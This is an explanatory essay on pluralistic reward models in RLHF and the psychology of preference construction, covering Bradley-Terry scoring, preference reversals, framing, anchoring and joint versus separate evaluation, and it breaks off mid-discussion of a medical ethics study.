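# If preferences are constructed when people are asked, what are pluralistic reward models fitting?

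## What do pluralistic reward models assume about annotators' answers?

A reward model is a program trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Developers use the scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Pluralistic reward models are a recent variety designed to preserve disagreements among the people who made those judgments.

Suppose a developer shows 100 annotators the same prompt and two responses, A and B. Sixty prefer A and forty prefer B. Ordinary training gives A a slightly higher score, and the finished chatbot will mostly answer in the manner of A. A pluralistic model is meant to preserve the 60/40 split, so that the forty still have some influence on what the system does. This treats the split as a fact about the 100 people. Psychologists who study judgment have long had reason to doubt that, because people form many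 such preferences while being asked, and a different but equivalent question can produce a different split.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Developers usually train chatbots on human judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first take a language model that can only continue a text and train it on examples until it answers questions. They then have annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and they train a reward model to predict the marks. Finally, the chatbot generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

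According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparison step usually records only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, although the annotator made the judgment under particular instructions, often under time pressure, and perhaps without being sure what the instructions meant. Developers also tend to discard the strength of the preference. On an early project at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, annotators used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and the developers reduced each mark to A or B before training.

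RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on internet text. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones, and AI systems now make many of the judgments that people used to make. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers still rely on comparisons where there is no correct answer to check, such as for tone, tact and advice on contested questions, and people can reasonably differ on these.

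### Why one score hides disagreement

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 0.60. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A was chosen sixty times and B forty times, the best gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.405. A wider gap would fit the sixty choices of A better, but it would worsen the fit to the forty choices of B by more.

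For one pair of responses, a single score for each can reproduce the split exactly, but it can't show why people split. Bradley-Terry assumes that every response has one underlying strength and that each comparison is a noisy reading of those strengths, so it treats the forty choices of B as noise around a scale that everybody shares. The gap between the scores is 0.405 whether sixty people firmly favour A and forty firmly favour B, or all hundred lean slightly towards A and waver.

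With a third response, a single set of scores may not fit the annotators' choices. Suppose sixty annotators rank A first, B second and C last, while the other forty rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. To fit the choices involving B, its score must be far above C's and slightly below A's. Those scores imply that almost everyone prefers A to C, but forty annotators prefer C.

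No set of scores satisfies all three results, so training produces a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given ample data and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of the vote against the others. In the example, B averages 70%, A 60% and C 20%, so the reward model ranks B first, although A beats both other responses head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known defect of Borda count and notes that developers who use the standard training objective adopt the rule without choosing it.

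The last step of RLHF then widens any gap between the scores, because the algorithm pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring response even when its lead is narrow. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the term for the amplification of majority views and the loss of variety in a chatbot's responses.

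### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems reflect the diversity of human values rather than a single average or majority view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard methods treat human variation as noise when it is signal, and distinguishes three things a pluralistic system might do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep cars where they are.

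A system with Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, presents all three positions. A steerable system argues faithfully from whatever priority it is told to adopt, such as access for people with limited mobility. A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does, so over many conversations half its replies favour the broad expansion.

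The distributional form depends most directly on numbers like 60/40. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a harmful opinion will turn up often if many people hold it, and that somebody has to decide which population is the target. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can match the overall split while making large errors about the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50/50 right.

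But the other two forms also depend on annotators' answers. One way to decide which positions belong in an Overton response is to require that a minimum share of the public support them. Steering a system to a group's outlook requires the group to have a fairly stable one. Halpern and colleagues propose a design that can serve all three purposes. They train several reward functions and weight them so that the total weight of those scoring response A above response B matches the share of annotators who prefer A, which they call pairwise calibration. A developer can then show the whole range of outputs, pick the one that suits a user, or draw one at random according to the weights.

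### What the annotator fraction leaves out

The quantity to match is the annotator fraction, the share of annotators who prefer one response to another for a given prompt. Halpern and colleagues define it as

$$p^{*}(x, y_1, y_2) = \Pr_{i \sim \mathcal{N}}\left[\, y_1 \succ_i y_2 \mid x \,\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\mathcal{N}$ is the population of annotators, and $y_1 \succ_i y_2$ means that annotator $i$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. So $p^{*}$ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and the sixty votes out of a hundred are an estimate of it. Another random hundred from the same population would typically give a count about five votes away from the true figure. The definition handles this sampling error well because it separates the population from the sample.

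The notation $p^{*}(x, y_1, y_2)$ has no term for how annotators were asked. The instructions might have told them to pick the more helpful response or the less harmful one. Response A might have appeared on the left or the right, and the screen might have offered a button for ties. Suppose fifty people favour A, thirty favour B and twenty see no difference. With a tie button, and with ties discarded, A's share is 62.5%. Without the button, the twenty must pick a response, and A's share can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. All of these figures would be recorded under the same symbol. A fuller notation would write $p^{*}_{e}$, where $e$ is the elicitation, the whole procedure that produces an answer, including wording, response format, options shown, order and instructions.

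In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that ordinary reward models compress the annotator's psychology, the interface and the framing of the comparison into one number, along with helpfulness and honesty. Siththaranjan and colleagues include such influences in "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the answers without reaching the reward model, from the annotator's identity to the day of the week. But their basic set-up assumes that the order of the two responses makes no difference. And if every annotator used the same screen and instructions, the data can't reveal how these affected the answers, because they never varied.

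Leaving out $e$ is harmless if the answers would be the same under any reasonable procedure. Halpern and colleagues come close to assuming this when they give each annotator a preference relation $\succ_i$ that covers every prompt and every pair of responses. Each annotator then has a settled ordering before the comparison begins, although elsewhere in the paper they call human preferences fluid and highly dependent on context, and give this as a reason not to sort annotators into fixed groups.

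Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind RLHF: each person has a preference about the response, the annotation task captures that preference, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. They observe that work on pluralism has challenged only the third. They consider the first two a fair approximation when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. Questions about values are less likely to, and annotators in existing datasets do sometimes contradict themselves.

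### Two kinds of invariance

The claim that a task captures a preference rests on two principles from rational choice theory. One is description invariance, which requires that a preference stay the same when the same options are described in different words. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman called it so basic that theorists build it into how they write down the options and rarely state it as a testable axiom. Writing the options as $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the annotator fraction builds in the same assumption.

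Tversky and Kahneman also showed how the principle fails, in a study where respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and its aftermath, while others read that 10 of 100 die. Later outcomes were likewise described in terms of either survival or deaths. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. A reward model fitted to the share preferring radiation would match either 18% or 44%, depending on which description the annotators had read.

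Description invariance needs to be applied carefully to chatbots, because wording is often part of what annotators are supposed to judge. A kinder phrasing of the same advice may be a better response. The principle applies most clearly to the instructions and to pairs whose differences in wording shouldn't matter.

Procedure invariance requires that a preference stay the same when it is elicited by a different but equivalent method. An annotator who picks response A over response B should also give A the higher mark when rating each from 1 to 5. Developers rely on this when they turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, works this way, though its ratings come from an AI system. The psychologist Paul Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference* that if a person's preferences shift between equivalent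 descriptions or equivalent methods, no utility function can represent them. A reward function is a utility function in this sense, because it assigns each response one number regardless of how the annotator was asked.

### Three views of what a preference is

Slovic opens his article with a passage by Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire with a view of human values, and each view gives a different reading of the sixty votes for A.

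Values may be like body temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, and people may report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The true share might then be 55% or 65%, and better instructions or a better interface would bring the measured share closer to it. Or people may know their values as they know the multiplication table, in which case sampling is the only serious source of error and a larger panel would fix it. Or people may often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. On that view, there may have been no true share until the developer asked, and both the annotators and the question helped produce the 60%.

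Tversky and Thaler judged that the constructive view best fits the research they had reviewed. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, made the more guarded claim that people do not always have well-defined preferences, which allows that they sometimes do. How often they do is an empirical question, and the 60/40 split would look the same in the data whether annotators already had preferences or constructed them when asked.

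## What is the evidence that people construct preferences while answering?

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer two equivalent questions and contradict themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. Many chose one bet but put the higher price on the other. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings.

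### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic gives a typical pair of bets. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, both bets win 9 chips:

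$$\text{safer bet: } \tfrac{11}{12}\times 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\times 24=9 \qquad\quad \text{long shot: } \tfrac{2}{12}\times 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\times 5=9$$

Each person first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. People chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. More than 40% of all participants therefore contradicted themselves by choosing the safer bet but asking more for the long shot.

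If a developer fitted a pluralistic reward model to the choices, the target for this pair would be about 50/50. If the developer fitted it to the prices instead, the target would be 88/12 in favour of the long shot, even though the people and the bets are the same.

Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they value the long shot at 20 chips and the safer bet at 10, but prefer the safer bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 20 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 10. They now have no bet and 10 fewer chips, and the experimenter can start again. Some people did stick to both answers, and Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could exploit them this way.

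Economists had reason to doubt the finding because their theories assume that people rank their options consistently. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals remained even when they offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the questions and had economists run the sessions. Other economists then raised the stakes, and one put the money on a desk in front of the participants, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat but left many.

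The effect also appears in more recent work. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, used real payments and again let people say they were indifferent. They asked one group to keep a written record of the bets and their own answers, expecting this to reduce contradictions. That group still reversed in the usual direction 19% of the time, and had more reversals than the group without a record.

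### Why choices and prices conflict

A reversal can arise in two ways. A person's choices may be intransitive, which means they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choosing and pricing may each give a sensible ranking, but different ones. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these apart by adding a sum of cash as a third option alongside the two bets.

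Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at 10 and the long shot at 20. She is then asked to choose between each bet and 15 in cash. If these choices match her prices, she will take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet. Together with her first choice, these form a circle. If she instead takes the cash over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she asked 20 for something she would give up for 15. If she takes the safer bet over the cash, she has underpriced the safer bet.

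Between 40% and 50% of the responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only 10% of these involved intransitive choices, and the other 90% broke procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" here describes a mismatch with the person's choices. Slovic warns against concluding that the choice shows the true preference and only the price is biased.

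A developer checking the quality of annotation data might look for annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and treat the rest as reliable. Most people in this experiment would have passed that test, because their choices were consistent with one another. They contradicted those choices only when they answered in a different format.

One explanation for the contradiction is scale compatibility, which means that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as their answer. A price is an amount of money, so the amount to win counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. Slovic and Lichtenstein had suggested that people start from the amount to win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. They would then set a higher price when they start from 79 chips than when they start from 12.

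If the compatibility explanation is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility therefore seems to cause a good part of the effect, but the remaining 24% needs another explanation.

Compatibility can also produce reversals when there is no risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% valued the later one more highly. This makes it hard to attribute the reversals entirely to people's trouble with probabilities.

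The second explanation is prominence. When people choose between options, they tend to pick the one that is better on the most important feature, which is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify. They give that feature less weight when they have to state how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another. In a study that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives, but it cost 55 million dollars, which was more per life saved than the other programme. When asked to choose between the two, 67% picked X.

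Other groups saw the same programmes with one of the four figures missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote that X would be as good as the other programme if it cost 40 million dollars would presumably reject it at 55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% favoured X. People therefore appear divided two to one when they choose between the programmes, but almost unanimous in wanting the cheaper one when they fill in the missing figure.

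Rating each option on a scale is like pricing or filling in figures, because the person has to assign an amount. Annotators who compare chatbot responses might therefore favour whichever quality seems most important, such as factual accuracy, more strongly than annotators who rate each response from 1 to 5. The experiments on bets and road safety can't show how large this difference would be for chatbots, but they give a reason to doubt that developers can convert ratings into comparisons without changing the apparent split.

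The reversals might instead come from carelessness or chance. In the casino, people who chose the safer bet were about as likely as everyone else to price the long shot higher, so their choices barely predicted their prices. This could happen if many people chose more or less at random between two bets they found equally good, and then all overpriced the long shot. Collins and James (2015) argue that the response format and randomness in choice together cause reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for random variation in people's preferences and found that answers were quite regular within each task, but that choosing and pricing seemed to call on different mental processes.

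### Describing the same outcomes in different words

Framing experiments keep the response format the same and change the description of the options. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) discusses the best-known one, in which participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain.

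A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome. The minority was about the same size as in the first group, but it now consisted of people who chose the certain outcome rather than the gamble.

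Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses depending on how they are described, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. If saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, people will prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths, because 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600.

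The effect has replicated well, though the original experiment overestimated its size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the disease problem and a dozen other well-known findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was clear, but about half as large as in the original experiment.

The two descriptions may not be equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The certain programme would then be better in the first version than in the second, so it would be reasonable to answer differently. To the extent that people read the descriptions this way, their different answers show that wording affects what they understand, and their values may be the same throughout. Developers face a similar difficulty in either case,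 because they can't tell from a recorded answer how the annotator read the question.

In an email exchange published in Sugden (2024), *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Kahneman described informal observations of people who discovered that they had given conflicting answers to the two versions of the disease problem. "Preference is gone," he wrote. These people were dumbfounded, and neither version seemed to them to reveal what they really wanted.

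Kahneman contrasted this with a problem about a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first decided to buy and didn't change their minds. Kahneman concluded that people regarded the answer about cash as closer to what they really wanted. These are recollections of informal studies, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that people who notice a conflict between their answers can sometimes say which one they stand by and sometimes can't.

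### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In a 2003 paper, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor, affected how much students would pay for products. This shouldn't happen if the students knew what the products were worth to them. The researchers asked the students whether they would buy things such as wine and small electronic goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered considerably more.

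Later results have been weaker and more mixed. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* (Brzozowicz and Krawczyk, 2022) reviews this work, including Li, Maniadis and Sedikides's 2020 meta-analysis of 53 studies from 24 articles. Li and colleagues found a moderate effect and concluded that it might be less robust than researchers had believed. Another team found that anchors had less influence on the prices of familiar goods, and none when people could plainly see that the number was uninformative.

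Brzozowicz and Krawczyk then tested whether anchors still work when people have to pay. They asked 218 students in Warsaw about a voucher for a portrait and almost 1,600 shoppers about a painted mug or a jar of flavoured honey. Each participant first said whether they would buy the item at a low or a high price and then stated the most they would pay.

Half of the participants answered a hypothetical question. The others made an offer for a real purchase. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and participants had to buy at that price if their offer was at least as high. Participants do best by offering the most they would really pay, because their offer doesn't affect the price. With the voucher, the experimenters carried out the purchase for only three people in each session, but nobody knew in advance who they would be.

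| Item | Low and high anchor (zloty) | Average hypothetical offer after low and high anchor | Average real offer after low and high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait voucher | 20 and 80 | 82 and 98 | 30 and 29 |
| Painted mug | 10 and 60 | 34 and 49 | 15 and 16 |
| Flavoured honey | 10 and 60 | 28 and 41 | 16 and 18 |

The high anchor raised hypothetical offers by 20% to 48%. It raised real offers for the honey by 14% and had no detectable effect on real offers for the voucher or the mug. The evidence that the anchor affected hypothetical offers more than real ones is weaker for the voucher than for the other two products, because the difference was not statistically significant. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk chose products whose market price few people would know, after an earlier attempt with mascara had produced no anchoring.

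Real money seems to reduce anchoring most when people are asked what they want. In most studies where people estimated facts, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, paying them for accuracy did little to reduce anchoring. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk suggest that people already try to get factual questions right. A hypothetical purchase has no right answer and people have nothing to lose, so they have less reason to move away from the anchor.

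### The case for stable preferences

Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm that reversals were real, later gave the best-known defence of stable preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden summarises this "discovered preference hypothesis" as the claim that people have stable, coherent preferences but may fail to act on them in an unfamiliar task. With enough experience and a good enough incentive, they work out what they want and choose accordingly. If this is right, the contradictions in the casino would be mistakes caused by inexperience.

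Several experiments support this. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes one in which Chu and Chu forced people with inconsistent answers through cycles of trades that lost them money. The participants soon stopped contradicting themselves and avoided the same mistake with new bets. Other researchers found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) reduced preference reversals by having people set their prices in repeated auctions.

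Feedback seems to be important. In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, participants made repeated choices between gambles. Only those who saw the outcome after each choice came to weigh probabilities more in line with standard economic theory.

But people can learn to be consistent without discovering what they want. Loomes and colleagues also describe work by Cherry and Shogren, who got similar effects by using hypothetical examples to teach people about the losing trades. Once participants learn that contradictions can lose them money, they can avoid contradictions by putting a lower price on the long shot, whether or not that price is closer to its real value to them. Lowering this price was the main effect of the losing trades.

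Auctions raise another problem, because the market price shows participants how others value the bet. In Cox and Grether's auctions, the person asking the lowest price sold the bet and received the second-lowest price. With more than three people, that price is below the typical asking price. If participants are unsure what a bet is worth and treat the market price as a hint, their own prices will fall. Prices for the long shot can fall more, because a bet with a large prize has a wider range of plausible values. Reversals then become rarer even if nobody has discovered a preference. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping, and prices in Cox and Grether's experiment did follow earlier market prices.

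People usually demand more to give up an item than they would pay to get it. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for shaping, this gap shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decay.

Part of the reason may be that markets correct only the mistakes that cost money. Suppose a woman offers 15 for a bet that is worth 10 to her. If the market price is 12, she buys at a loss and has a reason to offer less next time. If the price is 8, she is happy with her purchase, and if it is 18, she buys nothing. Neither outcome gives her a reason to notice that her offer was too high. Even if she has a settled valuation, she may go on misstating it for as long as the market runs.

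Kahneman also objected that, under Plott's hypothesis, consistent choices count as a sign of underlying preferences and only inconsistent choices need a special explanation. He drew a comparison with vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge how far away things are, and they use it in clear weather too, so studying the mistake helps to explain accurate perception. Similarly, the habits that lead people to contradict themselves may also produce answers that happen to agree.

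A more moderate position fits the evidence better. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) propose in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and that these preferences settle with experience. They asked 84 students to judge unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions, some heard the noises, and some chose between pairs. Preferences stabilized fastest among students who had faced difficult choices, where a better option on one feature was worse on another. Making choices, and making them repeatedly, also increased stability.

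A preference can be stable even if its starting point was arbitrary, which complicates the argument over whether people discover their preferences. In the experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, an arbitrary anchor moved the general level of students' offers, but the students still offered more for better versions of a product. Their answers were consistent with one another, so consistency alone can't show that someone had a preference before the first question.

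### What this means for annotation

Annotators lack the kind of experience that made answers more consistent in the experiments, even though they repeat the same kind of task many times. They usually move on to a new prompt and new responses, and they rarely learn what followed from their choice. They don't have to use the chatbot that results, and they lose nothing if two of their answers conflict. So even if they are paid real money, they are closer to the shoppers who answered hypothetically than to those who had to buy the honey.

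A developer could add feedback by telling annotators how often they agree with their colleagues. But uncertain annotators could then take their colleagues' answers as a hint about what to say, like the market price in the auctions. Agreement might rise because annotators had adopted one another's answers, which would be a poor way to make the data more reliable for a model meant to preserve disagreement.

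Expertise offers some protection. An experienced programmer comparing two pieces of code may have settled views about what makes code good, as Hoeffler and Ariely would predict. But experts can still be swayed by a question's wording. In the lung cancer study that Tversky and Kahneman discussed (McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, 1982), physicians were as susceptible to framing as other respondents.

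People may still have some stable preferences. Experimenters choose options that are close in value, such as two bets with the same average winnings, so that a small change in emphasis can reverse the answer. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and it would be a mistake to extend it to every judgment an annotator makes.

A simple example shows why the difference matters. Suppose annotators judge two responses on accuracy and kindness, giving accuracy a weight $w$ and kindness a weight $1-w$. If A is better on both, every annotator should prefer it whatever the weights. Now suppose that A is 2 points better on accuracy and B is 3 points better on kindness. An annotator prefers A when

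$$2w > 3(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.6.$$

A question that draws attention to kindness might lower someone's weight on accuracy from 0.65 to 0.55 and change their answer from A to B. Someone whose weight fell from 0.9 to 0.8 would still choose A. The share preferring A therefore depends both on lasting differences between annotators and on how many of them are close enough to 0.6 for the question to change their answer. Annotators are also most likely to disagree on pairs like this, where each response has something the other lacks.

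## Why do side-by-side and one-at-a-time judgments differ?

Annotators who see two responses side by side can measure each against the other, but annotators who score one without seeing the other can't. Psychologists call these arrangements joint and separate evaluation. They can produce opposite rankings even when everyone answers on the same scale, which distinguishes this contrast from the one between choosing and pricing bets.

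### Why fewer dishes can seem worth more

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a shop where dinnerware usually cost $30 to $60 a set. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It had 31 intact pieces in all, and a buyer could throw the broken ones away.

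Students who saw only the smaller set would pay $32.69 on average, while those who saw only the larger set would pay $23.25. A third group saw both sets and would pay $29.70 for the smaller one and $32.03 for the larger. Hsee uses the term "less-is-better effect" for cases where people who judge options separately value the one that is worth less more highly.

His explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. People find it hard to judge whether an attribute's value is good if they don't know its usual range or typical value. Few students know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot for a set of dinnerware, but they all know that broken saucers are bad, so students who see only one set judge it mainly by its condition. Those who see both sets can compare 31 pieces with 24, so they give the number of pieces more weight.

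A chatbot's answer could have the same structure. An annotator who reads a single answer about a medicine may not know whether the four side effects it lists are nearly all of them or only a few, but will notice a clumsy sentence at once. The same answer looks incomplete next to one that lists nine.

This could move an annotator fraction. In the earlier example, response A was 2 points better on accuracy and B was 3 points better on kindness, so annotators preferred A if their weight on accuracy, $w$, was above 0.6. Suppose that annotators who see one response at a time can detect only half of the difference in accuracy. They then give A the higher score only when

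$$1\times w > 3(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.75.$$

In this example, annotators with weights between 0.6 and 0.75 would choose A in a comparison but give B the higher score when scoring each response alone. They care about accuracy and kindness as much as before, but the second response changes what they can see.

Hsee also points out that nobody who saw only one dinnerware set knowingly preferred fewer dishes to more. That ranking appears only when a researcher compares the averages of two groups. If a developer collects separate ratings from different annotators and turns them into comparisons, the data may likewise contain a preference that no annotator would recognise.

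### How well the effect replicates

The less-is-better effect has replicated more reliably than its reversal in joint evaluation. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. In separate evaluation, people again valued the smaller dinnerware set more, by 0.76 standard deviations. In joint evaluation, they valued the larger set more by only 0.09 standard deviations, which was too little to distinguish from no difference. People who saw two servings of ice cream together valued the larger one more, but this effect was also weaker than in the original study.

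SIPS's 2025 talk about this replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, suggested that Hsee's mechanism may be wrong. The replication reproduced his surprising finding, that people who see only one set value the smaller set much more, but not the seemingly obvious one, that people who see both will pay more for the larger set. Under Hsee's mechanism, they should pay more because they notice that it has seven more intact pieces. Perhaps many of them still minded the broken pieces. Seeing both sets did, however, eliminate the smaller set's large advantage.

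A study of job candidates gave a similar result. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) repeated a study by Hsee (1996) that asked people what they would pay two computer programmers, one with more experience and one with better grades. The replication was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before Wong and Feldman collected any data. The 896 American participants read about one or both of two candidates. Candidate J had completed 70 similar coding projects and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while candidate S had completed 10 projects and had an average of 4.9.

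Participants who saw only candidate S offered clearly more than those who saw only J (g = 0.47, or about half a standard deviation). Among participants who saw both, the difference was 0.05, so the preference for S vanished but did not reverse. In Hsee's original study, participants who saw both favoured J, though the difference was not statistically significant.

J's average offer was about $9,000 higher when participants could also see S, on a salary scale that rose in steps of $10,000. The average offer to S hardly changed. This fits the idea that 70 projects look impressive only next to 10. But by the same reasoning, 10 projects should look poor next to 70, and participants didn't lower their offers to S.

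If the offers follow bell curves with equal spread, these differences mean that a randomly chosen offer to S is higher than a randomly chosen offer to J roughly 63% of the time in separate evaluation and 51% of the time in joint evaluation. A pluralistic reward model would have to preserve a clear majority in separate evaluation and a nearly even split in joint evaluation.

Wong and Feldman kept the original study's five-point grade scale, which may have confused Americans used to four points. They think it more likely that people's views of such candidates have changed since the 1990s.

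### Saving lives and relieving suffering

Giving to charity involves moral values more directly than judging dinnerware or salaries does. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found a full reversal when people decided how much they would give. Of every $1,000 it received, charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives.

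People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $254 if it was B and $156 if it was A. Those who saw both said they would give $310 to B and $102 to A. Few people know how many lives a charity should save with $1,000, but spending 60% on administration sounds high. Part of the change may have a simpler cause, since people who saw both charities had to divide at most $500 between them.

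In a second study, Caviola and colleagues paired a charity that saved two lives and had low administrative costs with one that saved five and had either low or high costs. When both had low costs, the more effective charity received $358 and the other $60. When the more effective charity spent 90% on administration, it received $241 and the other $161. People who could compare the number of lives saved still cared about administration, so the comparison hadn't uncovered a concern only for saving lives.

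In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) examined a harder trade-off by asking participants how ethical it was to fund programmes for patients with an invented cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved a larger percentage of patients, while the other relieved a symptom such as chest pain, depression or migraine. The paper reports 500 participants across three studies, although the samples remaining after exclusions total 413.

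The first study showed participants both programmes together and varied the kind of answer they gave. Some chose which programme was more ethical, and others rated both from −4 to +4. A third group filled in a missing survival rate, a matching task like the one with the road safety programmes. Excluding ties, the programme that saved more lives won 57% of the time in choices, 62% in ratings and 85% in matching. Scale compatibility may be why survival counted for more in matching, where the answer was a survival rate.

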